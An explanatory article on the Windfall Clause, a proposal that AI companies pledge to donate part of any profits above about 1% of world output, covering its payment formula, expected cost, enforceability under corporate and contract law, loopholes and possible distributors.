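# The Windfall Clause: a pledge by AI companies to share extreme profits

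## What the pledge says and how the payment is calculated

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) promises to donate part of its profits to benefit humanity broadly if those profits ever reach a very large fraction of the world's annual economic output. The company signs while such profits are still a remote possibility. It owes little or nothing unless they materialize, in which case it owes more than any company has ever given to charity.

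The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a "common good principle", under which people should build machines far more capable than themselves only for everyone's benefit and in line with ethical ideals that most people share. He suggested that a company could act on this principle by setting a very high profit ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. It would handle profits below the ceiling as usual and share anything above it with humanity. Since hardly any company could expect to earn that much, the promise would cost almost nothing to make.

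Six researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, developed the suggestion into a proposal. They published a short version (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and then a full report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both titled *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, employed the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, and helped fund the report. The researchers present the pledge as a starting point for discussion and are "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

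### Who promises what, and when

The company that makes the pledge is called the signatory. It contracts with a distributor, a body that receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. Profits are defined as income before income taxes, and windfall profits are annual profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the total value of everything the world produces in a year. A university or a state could in principle sign, but *The Windfall Clause* focuses on private companies, partly because they lead AI development and partly because their directors have duties to shareholders that might be an obstacle to signing.

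The pledge has to take effect before any one company has a serious prospect of windfall profits. Lawyers would call this an ex ante commitment. The main reason for the timing is that signing costs a company very little when it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of such profits. Once it can see the money coming, it would be giving up a fortune, and its directors would struggle to justify that. The timing also helps politically, because people bargain more sensibly over how to divide a fortune when nobody has it yet, and a company that already has it can spend some of it fighting any attempt to take a share. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which people gave more when they committed in advance, before they felt the money was theirs. Those studies concern individuals, so they apply to companies only through the people who run them.

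### Why share the money, and why a company might agree

The first concern behind the pledge is that many people could become unemployable through no fault of their own if AI systems come to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than they can. The paper treats this as a possibility worth preparing for, not as a prediction. Even if jobs survive, the gains from AI could go mostly to the shareholders of a few companies, since AI may favour very large businesses and a small part of the population owns most shares. Wealth on that scale buys political influence, which could last for a long time if the same few companies stayed dominant.

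The change could also come fast enough to overwhelm institutions. Payments from a windfall would give people who had lost their livelihoods an income, which might make drastic political reactions less likely. Finally, the clause is also meant to set a norm. AI companies had published many statements of ethical principle by 2020, and critics had dismissed a good part of them as "ethics washing". A contract that could one day cost a company money would be harder to dismiss.

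None of this gives a company a selfish reason to sign. Drawing on research into corporate social responsibility, "The Windfall Clause" argues that a signatory could win goodwill from customers, recruit more easily and face less political risk. On recruitment, it cites a finding by the economists Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. That finding is a correlation, and it concerns reputations that companies earned by what they were already doing. It is unclear whether a promise about the remote future would appeal to machine learning engineers in the same way.

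The argument from political risk has a historical precedent. While the United States was developing the atomic bomb, the Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made profits so large that they became a political liability. Fearing criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A company with windfall profits from AI would have far more to fear, and a pledge to share them worldwide gives foreign governments a reason to object if the home government seizes the company.

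Signing could also backfire by looking like a boast. A company that promises to share profits of a trillion dollars seems to be announcing that it expects to earn them, which invites ridicule from some people and scrutiny from politicians. The authors reply that a signature is mild evidence that the company does not expect a windfall, because directors who look after their shareholders will be less willing to sign the more likely a windfall is. The logic is sound, though the authors doubt that the public would follow it.

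### The windfall function

The formula that turns profits into a payment is called the windfall function. The authors offer one version as an illustration, and it works like a progressive income tax. The company takes its profits for the year, including those of its subsidiaries, and divides them by GWP for the same year, using an estimate from an agreed body such as the World Bank. It then applies a marginal rate to each slice:

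- 0% on profits up to 0.1% of GWP
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10% of GWP
- 50% on profits above 10% of GWP

A company with profits equal to 2% of GWP, for example, would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and a fifth of the remaining 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total would be 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

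In the other example, which uses dollars, a company makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expected GWP to be $268 trillion that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. Its total for the year is $488.12 billion.

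The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, forecasts world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. Applying the brackets to this forecast shows what they mean at today's scale.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits in 2026 dollars | Payment | Payment as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $126 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | $631 billion | $5 billion | 0.8% |
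| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $264 billion | 10.5% |
| 5% | $6.31 trillion | $1.02 trillion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 18.1% |
| 20% | $25.3 trillion | $8.60 trillion | 34.0% |

The last two rows are hard to believe. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company with a healthy profit margin of 20% would need revenue equal to half of GWP for its profits to reach 10% of GWP.

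*The Windfall Clause* gives six aims for this design. The first is transparency. Anyone with the company's accounts and a GWP estimate can check the payment, which helps prevent disputes and makes a court more likely to enforce the contract. The second is scale-sensitivity, which is why the pledge measures profits against the world economy. A fixed ceiling like Bostrom's trillion dollars shrinks relative to the economy as the economy grows, and it would shrink very quickly if AI sped up growth. By IMF figures, a trillion dollars was about 1.4% of average annual world output between 2008 and 2017, but it is only 0.8% of the 2026 forecast.

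The payments should also be large enough for the problems they are meant to ease, an aim the paper calls adequacy. It notes that $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. That is true, but the pledge is global, and $488 billion spread evenly over ten billion people comes to about $49 each per year, which would not replace anybody's wages. The money could do a great deal if it went to the poorest people or to cheap and effective health programmes. It would fall well short as insurance against mass unemployment unless profits climbed much further up the table.

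The 1% bracket, which covers profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, is meant to secure what *The Windfall Clause* calls pre-windfall commitment. Large American companies typically give roughly 1% to charity already, so the cost is bearable. The payments get the company used to paying and the distributor used to spending, and they leave a record that the company regarded itself as bound. They can do this only if profits stay in the bracket for some years. *The Windfall Clause* considers a sudden jump across it unlikely. Such a jump would take a tenfold rise in profits, but the assumption looks less safe the faster AI transforms the economy.

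The pledge should also align incentives, meaning that a signatory should always be better off earning more. Under the illustrative function, a company keeps at least half of every extra dollar before tax. Its total payment never jumps when it crosses a threshold, because the higher rate applies only to profits above that threshold. Bostrom's ceiling, taken literally, fails this test. A company that must give away everything above a trillion dollars has no financial reason to earn more than that, and it has a strong reason to spend any excess before it counts as profit.

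The sixth aim is competitiveness, meaning that signatories should not fall behind rivals that have not signed. The authors defend the pledge by arguing that any company earning more than 1% of GWP is already extraordinarily successful and can still invest enormous sums. They admit that the 20% rate amounts to a second layer of corporate tax, and that taxes on companies tend to reduce investment.

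### Would any company ever owe anything?

One objection is that the clause will never be triggered. *The Windfall Clause* lists only one company whose profits passed even the 0.1% line in 2018. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP, and would have owed some $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, which the paper gives as approximately 0.06% of GWP (dividing gives closer to 0.07%). Both profit figures are after tax, but the pledge counts profits before tax, so a strict calculation would put both companies somewhat higher. The paper reports finding no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

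The thresholds have risen since then. Under the IMF's forecast for 2026, a company would start to owe money at about $126 billion of pre-tax profit, more than Aramco's reported profit in 2018. A company that earned $200 billion before tax would owe about $740 million, less than half a per cent of its profits. The 20% bracket would begin at $1.26 trillion, over eleven times Aramco's 2018 profit. If the IMF's projection holds, that bracket will begin at $1.58 trillion by 2031.

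The objection is correct about the present, since the function would yield little by the standards of the companies concerned. The Windfall Clause report accepts this. It presents the pledge as a measure for a narrow set of unlikely futures and leaves the rest to other policies. But the pledge is arguably narrower than the report suggests. The function applies to each company separately, so it would collect far less from an oligopoly than from a single dominant company. Suppose AI profits reach 5% of GWP. If one company earns them all, it owes 0.809% of GWP. If ten companies earn equal shares, each earns 0.5% and owes 0.004%, and together they owe 0.04%, about a twentieth as much, even though workers have lost the same amount of income in both cases.

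### What signing costs

To estimate how much a company gives up on the day it signs, the paper reuses the $5 trillion example. It assumes that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever, and nothing otherwise. The date is based on a survey of AI researchers, which gave 2061 as the median year in which machines would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks.

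Money due in the distant future is worth less than money due now, so they discount at 10% a year, about what it costs an internet software company to raise capital. The first payment is 41 years away. In billions of dollars, the sum is

488.12 × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = 488.12 × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 64.9

That is the present cost if the windfall were certain. One per cent of that cost is $649 million in 2010 dollars. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash in 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

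The calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year to discount at 10%. The standard method is to divide by 1.1, because a dollar invested at 10% becomes $1.10 after a year. A dollar due in a year is therefore worth about 91 cents today, not 90. The difference is small over one year, but it adds up over 41 years and the endless series of payments after that. Dividing by 1.1 gives a present cost of $108 billion and an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, which is two thirds higher than the published figure and 2.6 times Gilead's donations. A large company could still afford this easily, so the correction does not defeat the argument.

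The inputs affect the expected cost far more than the slip does. The cost rises in direct proportion to the chance of success, and steeply as the payment date gets closer. The next table keeps the paper's annual payment of $488.12 billion, uses standard discounting, and varies the chance of success and the payment date. Amounts are in 2010 dollars.

| Years until payments begin | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
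|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $54 billion |
| 20 | $8 billion | $80 billion | $399 billion |
| 10 | $21 billion | $207 billion | $1.04 trillion |

A company that sees one chance in ten of a windfall a decade from now gives up about $207 billion by signing, and gains in goodwill or recruitment would not obviously cover that. The more likely a company is to earn a windfall, the more it can expect the pledge to cost. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges this problem, calls the project time-sensitive, and suggests that a company with better prospects might sign up to smaller payments. It also argues that a company that refuses to sign should not assume it would keep everything, since a public facing mass unemployment and one extremely rich company would press its government to tax or seize the money anyway. If so, the pledge partly replaces money the company would have lost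 regardless, and the company gets credit for generosity decades before it pays. The low estimate also matters in law, because the paper's case that directors may sign at all rests on the pledge's expected cost on the day they make it.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why a pledge that costs companies so little could still be worth much to the public. The first is that some benefits need no payment. People may worry less about AI if they know that a share of any windfall is already promised to them, and other companies may feel pressure to match the commitment. These benefits depend on people hearing of the promise and believing it. The second reason seems stronger. A company rightly discounts a bill due in 2060 at 10% a year, but a society has no reason to discount the harm of a permanent concentration of wealth and power at that rate. A windfall that barely affects a company's books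 in 2019 can therefore matter a great deal to the people alive when it happens.

### Other ways to write the formula

One could easily move the lines between brackets, add more brackets, or let the rate rise smoothly, at some loss of clarity. *The Windfall Clause* also considers changing the base, and regards the company's market value, the total price of its shares, as especially promising. Managers can shrink reported profits by spending more, but they cannot easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Investors also price in profits years before a company earns them, so a pledge based on market value could require payments much sooner. The drawback is that a company might have to pay in a year when it had made no profit.

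A company could also pay in shares instead of cash. Once its profits or market value passed a set level, it would issue new shares to a nonprofit, which would then receive part of all future profits. This would reduce every existing shareholder's stake. *The Windfall Clause* suggests using contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event occurs, in this case a windfall. It recommends non-voting shares, to avoid the legal complications of a change in control of the company. Paying in shares could also make it easier to raise money, because the company could sell new investors a class of stock with first claim on the profits, ahead of the nonprofit.

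A different approach limits what each investor can receive and gives away the rest. When the paper was written, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times what they had put in. Such a cap directly addresses the wealth of individual shareholders, which the windfall function does not take into account. It also means that shareholders who reach the cap have nothing more to gain from the company's success.

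The illustrative function is based on pre-tax profits and makes no allowance for tax. Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has pointed out that the pledge and a high tax could together take more than 100% of a company's profits. If the company cannot deduct its payments from its taxable income, the combined rate on additional profit exceeds 100% once the tax rate passes 80% in the 20% bracket, or 50% in the top one. American law lets companies deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income, so the deduction would not help much. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the combined rate stays well below 100%, but *The Windfall Clause* itself says that a windfall would put a government under pressure to tax much more heavily.

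The proposals for handling overlap between the pledge and taxes lack detail. A 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues proposes relief for signatories once the pledge and taxes together exceed some reasonable threshold. Under the 2020 report's proposal, a company could ask an independent body to rule that a tax had replaced part or all of the pledge. The report would count a broad and legitimate global tax, but not a badly designed national one. It acknowledges that this distinction would be hard to write into a contract in advance.

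## Whether the promise would bind a company rich enough to owe it

Decades could pass between the signing of the pledge and the first large payment. In that time, shareholders could challenge the directors who signed, and later managers could try to get out of the pledge. Most of the legal analysis so far comes from O'Keefe and colleagues and concerns Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

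### May directors sign?

American courts rarely treat a promise to give away profits as a breach of the duty that directors of an ordinary company have to act in its best interests. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to a decision that directors made on good information and without a personal stake, even if it turns out badly. Otherwise directors would avoid risks that are worth taking on average. Courts apply the rule to charitable gifts too, on the theory that they earn the company goodwill, and accept benefits that are intangible or uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift. But a director who worked for the distributor would probably lose this protection, because Delaware judges doubt that a nonprofit's employees are independent of its major donors.

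Delaware also requires corporate gifts to be "reasonable". As a guide, judges use the limit on tax deductions for such gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. The one Delaware case on the point is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which shareholders sued after the oil company Occidental Petroleum agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. The parties reached a settlement that included the gift, but disagreed about whether it came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right, finding the gift "within the range of reasonableness", and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling. The case is thin support for a pledge that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge who approves a settlement rules on whether the compromise is fair, and a full trial might have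 gone differently.

Payments under the pledge could well exceed the guide of 10% of profits. With the illustrative function, they do so once a company earns about 1.9% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision to sign as of the day it was made. On that view, the relevant figure is the pledge's expected cost, not the payments it might later require.

*The Windfall Clause* compares the pledge to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He made over $5.3 billion from them, before tax, in 2012 and 2013. In hindsight that was absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but the grant was probably sensible when it was made. Companies are clearly allowed to pay people this way.

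The comparison holds for timing, but the goodwill a company gains from the pledge has no market price, unlike the work an executive does in return for options. The size of the expected cost matters too. The $1.1 billion in the corrected version of the report's example is within the guide of a tenth of taxable income for a company with at least $11 billion of such income, as several technology giants have. A young AI company that loses money has no taxable income, so a judge who took the guide literally would not let it promise anything. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a windfall a decade away, the expected cost would be $207 billion, which is more than a tenth of any company's income. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, but they do not say how soon counts as imminent.

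Judging by their accounts, the leading AI companies are nowhere near profitable enough to owe money under the pledge. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to a filing that the law professor Maroussia Lévesque cites in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The 20% bracket begins at an annual profit a thousand times that loss. A shareholder who wanted to stop a pledge would point to the share price instead of current profits, because the price reflects the profits investors expect.

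English directors have more freedom still, which matters because Google DeepMind is an English company. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge concludes that an English court would overrule directors only if they acted in bad faith, or so unreasonably that no reasonable director could have agreed with them. Chinese company law goes further and directs companies to "bear social responsibilities". O'Keefe and colleagues regard that provision as aspirational, but stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

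### Companies with a public purpose

Some AI companies have changed the duty their directors owe. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI recently became one. Their directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Barbara Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, but he offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that refusing would have breached their duties. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

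It would also make a Windfall Clause easier to defend. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so its directors would not have to show that the goodwill from the pledge is worth what it costs. They could perhaps sign even if a windfall looked likely, though they would still have to weigh the cost to shareholders.

The same latitude lets directors do nothing. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Project Liberty's *the new trend in tech public benefit corporations*, calls the obligations "for all practical purposes, unenforceable".

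Lévesque, whose study the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, reaches a similar view by examining how the companies behave. She compares Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which combines its public benefit status with a special trust. She finds that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, largely because AI is so expensive that they must keep raising money. In *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the study, she expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, although they also allow shareholder activism and claims under securities law. With only three companies to compare, it is hard to know how they would have behaved without these structures. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises a different concern, which is that such charters protect a company's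 mission from its shareholders when other groups around a private AI company may be the bigger threat.

A Windfall Clause would give an outsider a claim to a definite sum and the right to sue for it, which the corporate form alone does not.

### Would a court enforce the promise?

In American law, a promise becomes a binding contract when each side gives something in exchange. The distributor could easily meet this requirement by agreeing to publicise the company's giving and set up charitable programmes. Bridge notes in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* that even a payment of one dollar would be enough.

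If the distributor gave nothing in return, the promise would be a gift, and courts do not normally enforce promises of gifts. They make an exception when somebody has relied on the promise (promissory estoppel). Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, a promised donation to a charity can bind the donor even without proof that the charity relied on it. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. Courts in California and New York still ask for evidence of reliance. O'Keefe and colleagues think that creating a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would provide that evidence.

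An exchange is still the safer basis for enforcing the pledge, because the *Restatement* allows judges to limit what they award for a broken promise made without one "as justice requires". Its commentary suggests that they seldom do so when the promise was to a charity, but its examples involve sums far smaller than $488 billion.

Shareholders might also ask a court to stop the payments when they fall due. To get an injunction in Delaware, they would have to win on the merits, show harm that money could not repair, and persuade the judge that blocking the payment was fairer than allowing it. Delaware courts appear to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as irreparable, even though money can repair lost profit, so the outcome would probably depend on fairness. The distributor is in a strong position on that question, because courts hardly ever cancel the contract rights of an innocent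 third party. In a 2012 dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought that the shareholders would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm, but he refused to rewrite the merger agreement because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms.

The third party has to be innocent. When the cosmetics company Revlon gave a friendly bidder special rights to keep out a hostile one, the court blocked those rights, apparently because it saw the friendly bidder as part of the scheme. A distributor that helped self-interested directors push through a pledge would run the same risk.

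Shareholders also have limited time to sue. Delaware courts normally allow three years from the decision for a claim that directors breached their duties, even if the shareholders did not know about the decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract that chartered seven of Seaboard's ships for ten years, allegedly to benefit insiders. The shareholder argued that the wrong continued for as long as the contract ran, but the court held that any wrong lay in the decision to sign. By the same logic, a shareholder in 2060 could not challenge a pledge that directors made in 2027. A company that wants certainty should therefore sign at least three years before a windfall starts to look likely, and be careful about amending the pledge later, since that could restart the three-year period.

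None of this helps if the company's own managers decide not to pay.

### Ways out of the contract

A signatory could try to book its windfall in another company in the same group. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and adding up the profits of all its subsidiaries. Multinationals used to be able to avoid American tax by keeping profits abroad, because the tax was due only when they brought the money back to the United States. The pledge can instead include profits wherever the group earns them. Drafters would also need a rule for companies that the signatory influences without owning a majority.

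Paying the money out early as dividends would not work either. A dividend comes out of profit and does not reduce it, so the company would owe just as much. Delaware companies may pay dividends only from their surplus, which is roughly what remains after their debts, and a binding pledge counts as a debt. In a comment on Bridge's opening post, Will Greenman suggested a subtler method, in which the company buys assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge replied that purchases on the necessary scale would clearly be in bad faith.

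The hardest case is the sale of the AI itself to a company that has not signed. Under the report's solution, the sale price counts as profit, so the distributor takes its share of that too. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion to the signatory and two thirds of that will go to the distributor, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. If an outside buyer offered $2 trillion, shareholders would keep only a third of it, about $667 billion, which is less than they would get without selling. They gain from a sale only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, in which case the distributor gains as well.

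This assumes that everybody knows what the technology is worth. Greenman described a case in which they don't. A large shareholder privately believes that a business unit has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, and pushes the company to sell the unit at market value to a company that has made no pledge. The buyer pays in its own shares, which the seller passes on to its shareholders. The sale produces little profit, so the seller owes little. If the windfall comes, the original shareholders collect it through the buyer, and the distributor gets nothing. To prove a breach, the distributor would have to convince a judge in advance that an unremarkable business unit might soon earn more than 1% of everything the world produces.

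O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other escape routes probably remain.

### A multi-trillion-dollar search for loopholes

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike thinks a signatory would have a strong financial incentive to find those routes. In a 2020 critique of the pledge, which Cullen O'Keefe posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), he imagines a signatory that makes $11 trillion a year and would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the pledge for that year alone. Somebody has to draft the clause long before then, when a windfall may never happen and nobody will pay much for the work. Even a drafting budget of $10 million, which Leike calls insanely high, would be a millionth of what the signatory could spend to escape the clause.

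The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original trillion-dollar ceiling. The same company would owe about $2 trillion under the illustrative function and the IMF's 2026 output forecast, so the ratio would be closer to 1 to 200,000. This hardly weakens the objection, because Leike knows of no legal battle that comes close.

His first example is the settlement in which American tobacco companies agreed to pay a group of states $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000 for the ratio to be a million to one. His most lopsided example is the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker over critical flyers. The defendants spent about £30,000 over ten years and McDonald's reportedly spent several million, a ratio still below 1,000 to one. The defendants lost,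 although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they had not had a fair trial.

Leike's ratio mixes two kinds of spending, though. His historical cases compare what each side spent on a lawsuit, while the $10 million is the cost of writing the contract. When the dispute came, the distributor could no longer fix the contract's wording, but it would hire its own lawyers. As the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out to Leike, people who stand to receive trillions have reason to spend trillions defending their claim, if they can raise the money.

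Brad West, replying to the post, argued that extra spending on lawyers soon stops helping, because once a company has hired excellent advocates and gone through all the evidence, the result depends mostly on the facts and the judge. This seems right about a trial, but it is less reassuring about other things a trillion dollars can buy, such as a campaign to change the law.

O'Keefe is "not very sold" on the critique. He would give the claim to one or a few distributors, because millions of separate beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit. The contract could also make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. His "gold standard" is to turn the claim into a security, a tradable asset. He does not explain why, but the distributor could sell part of the claim to pay for lawyers, and the buyers would be wealthy investors who would also gain from making the company pay. Leike's tobacco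 example is a rough precedent, since some states created financial instruments based on the payments due to them. However, investors would keep whatever part of the windfall they had bought, and they would have bought it cheaply, while a windfall still looked unlikely.

The small early payments would also help, because they could fund extensive legal advice. A signatory with profits of 0.5% of gross world product would pay about $5 billion a year.

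### What the distributor could win

Even a well-funded distributor needs a court that can order a useful remedy. Bridge argues that English law offers no satisfactory remedy for many of the most likely breaches. He was a law student when he wrote this, recommended that drafters get a barrister's opinion, and shelved the project in 2023, so his conclusions are best treated as a warning that nobody has yet checked thoroughly.

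The usual remedy in England is damages, which are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Damages work well enough if the windfall has arrived and the company refuses to pay, but badly for an early breach such as the sale Greenman described. The court would have to value the chance of future profits, and English judges award nothing for a chance they consider "remote speculation". The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, which is an order to do what the contract says. Judges may refuse, and are likely to if money would be an adequate remedy or if the distributor gave nothing in exchange for the promise. They will also refuse if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

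A company might therefore decide that breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it, which lawyers call efficient breach. If it breaks the promise, it will at worst pay about what it owed plus legal costs, and it may pay nothing. Drafters cannot solve this by adding a huge fine, because English courts do not enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's interests. Bridge acknowledges that this reasoning leaves out the company's reputation and political position, which could suffer badly if much of the world expected a share.

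Bridge proposes several repairs but doesn't fully trust any of them. A panel of experts could estimate the chance of a windfall instead of a judge, but the company would try to fill it with people sceptical about AI. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, though he thinks a court would probably strike this out as a disguised penalty. Payment in a special class of shares looks more promising, because English judges treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. The contract could also ban particular manoeuvres. For example, if the company had to give a day's notice before exchanging AI technology for shares, the distributor would have time to seek an injunction.

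American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts between businesses, which would help against tricks that nobody foresaw. English courts have traditionally been hostile to such duties, and Bridge advises companies to choose another country's law. But changing the law would solve only part of the problem, because the rules on damages are broadly similar across common law countries. Bridge also sees a small risk that the British competition authority would void the pledge if many companies adopted it and urged their rivals to join. He advises against loud publicity, but without it a signatory would lose much of the goodwill that justified signing.

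### Power over the courts

All of this assumes that courts keep working roughly as they do now. A company that owed windfall payments would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers and witnesses. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and giving the distributor an ownership stake in the company. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in court. That access could matter a lot if AI did most of the legal work, but the distributor would be relying on the company to hand the system over.

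The pledge would help a little, since every payment leaves the company with less money to use in this way. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that it could stop such a company from ignoring its promise. They add that a breakdown in the rule of law would cause problems well beyond the Windfall Clause, including for a government that tried to tax the same company.

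## Who would spend the money, and the effect on power and on races between companies

If a windfall came, the distributor could receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so whoever ran it would be powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor's design open. They sketch three versions in an appendix but say a real one might combine them or look entirely different.

### Three possible distributors

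The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants only to projects with good evidence of improving welfare at low cost. Its managers would be experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. Most of the safeguards deal with bribery and pressure from governments. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant. They could vote anonymously, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. A cap on each grant, or on each country's total, would limit the damage a corrupt manager could do.

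The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to monitor the fund's managers and take them to court, as the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposes for charities. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust. Its trustees could pay the money out or invest it for people in the future, and beneficiaries could sue trustees who neglected their duties. In case a government tried to seize the money, the contract could name several trusts in different countries and stop paying any that were taken over. O'Keefe and colleagues do not work out how to run a trust with billions of beneficiaries, or whether it would legally count as a charity.

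The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which cover problems such as poverty, hunger and disease. An oversight body would divide the money among specialised teams, for example in health or infrastructure, and could merge or close teams that did badly. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would sit on its board. One team might work on unemployment caused by automation, perhaps by paying people to study or take part in community life.

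### Effective, fair and attractive to companies

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate and appealing to companies, but they accept that these aims can conflict. The best opportunities for charity are mostly in the poorest countries, so a fund that aimed only to do the most good would spend little in rich ones, even if AI had put many people there out of work. The contract could guarantee each country a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. That would make the fund easier to defend politically, but it would do less good with the same money.

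Equal cash payments are easy to understand, and no official chooses who benefits. But the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. Equal payments would also give a billionaire as much as someone who had just lost their livelihood.

Winning companies' support is the hardest aim to combine with accountability. In each sketch, the signatory gets something in return for its money. The grant-making fund could require recipients to publicise the company's support. The trust could offer to buy the company or its assets, which would send some of the money back to shareholders. The AI for Good Fund could accept the company's own AI systems in place of cash, but only if a team asked for them. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting companies influence how the distributor spends the money. That might help win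 signatures, but one purpose of the pledge is to reduce this kind of influence.

### Sharing income without sharing control

The pledge limits a company's power only to the extent that this power comes from money. A signatory would still decide what its AI does, who may use it and on what terms. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this and say they largely avoid the question of who should control advanced AI. Paying in shares would still leave these decisions with the company, because they recommend non-voting shares.

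The clause would also reduce the company's wealth only modestly. A company with profits equal to 2% of GWP in 2026 would still keep roughly $2.26 trillion before tax, which is more than enough to buy political influence.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that organisations funded by the pledge could counter the company's lobbying. But those organisations would depend on the company's profits. Regulating a monopoly could shrink the payments, so citizens would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues also list governments' reluctance to interfere among a company's reasons to sign. A pledge could therefore protect a dominant company from measures that would do more to limit its power.

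The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested an alternative that would share control as well as income. His "Sovereign Automation Fund" would acquire shares in AI companies and give people votes as well as dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, and that boards commonly use takeover defences to stop anyone from acquiring more than 10–15% of a company. Alphabet's share structure would make it impossible to buy control. These are good reasons to think companies would prefer the Windfall Clause, but much of its appeal to them is that they would keep control.

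### Would managers end up directing the money?

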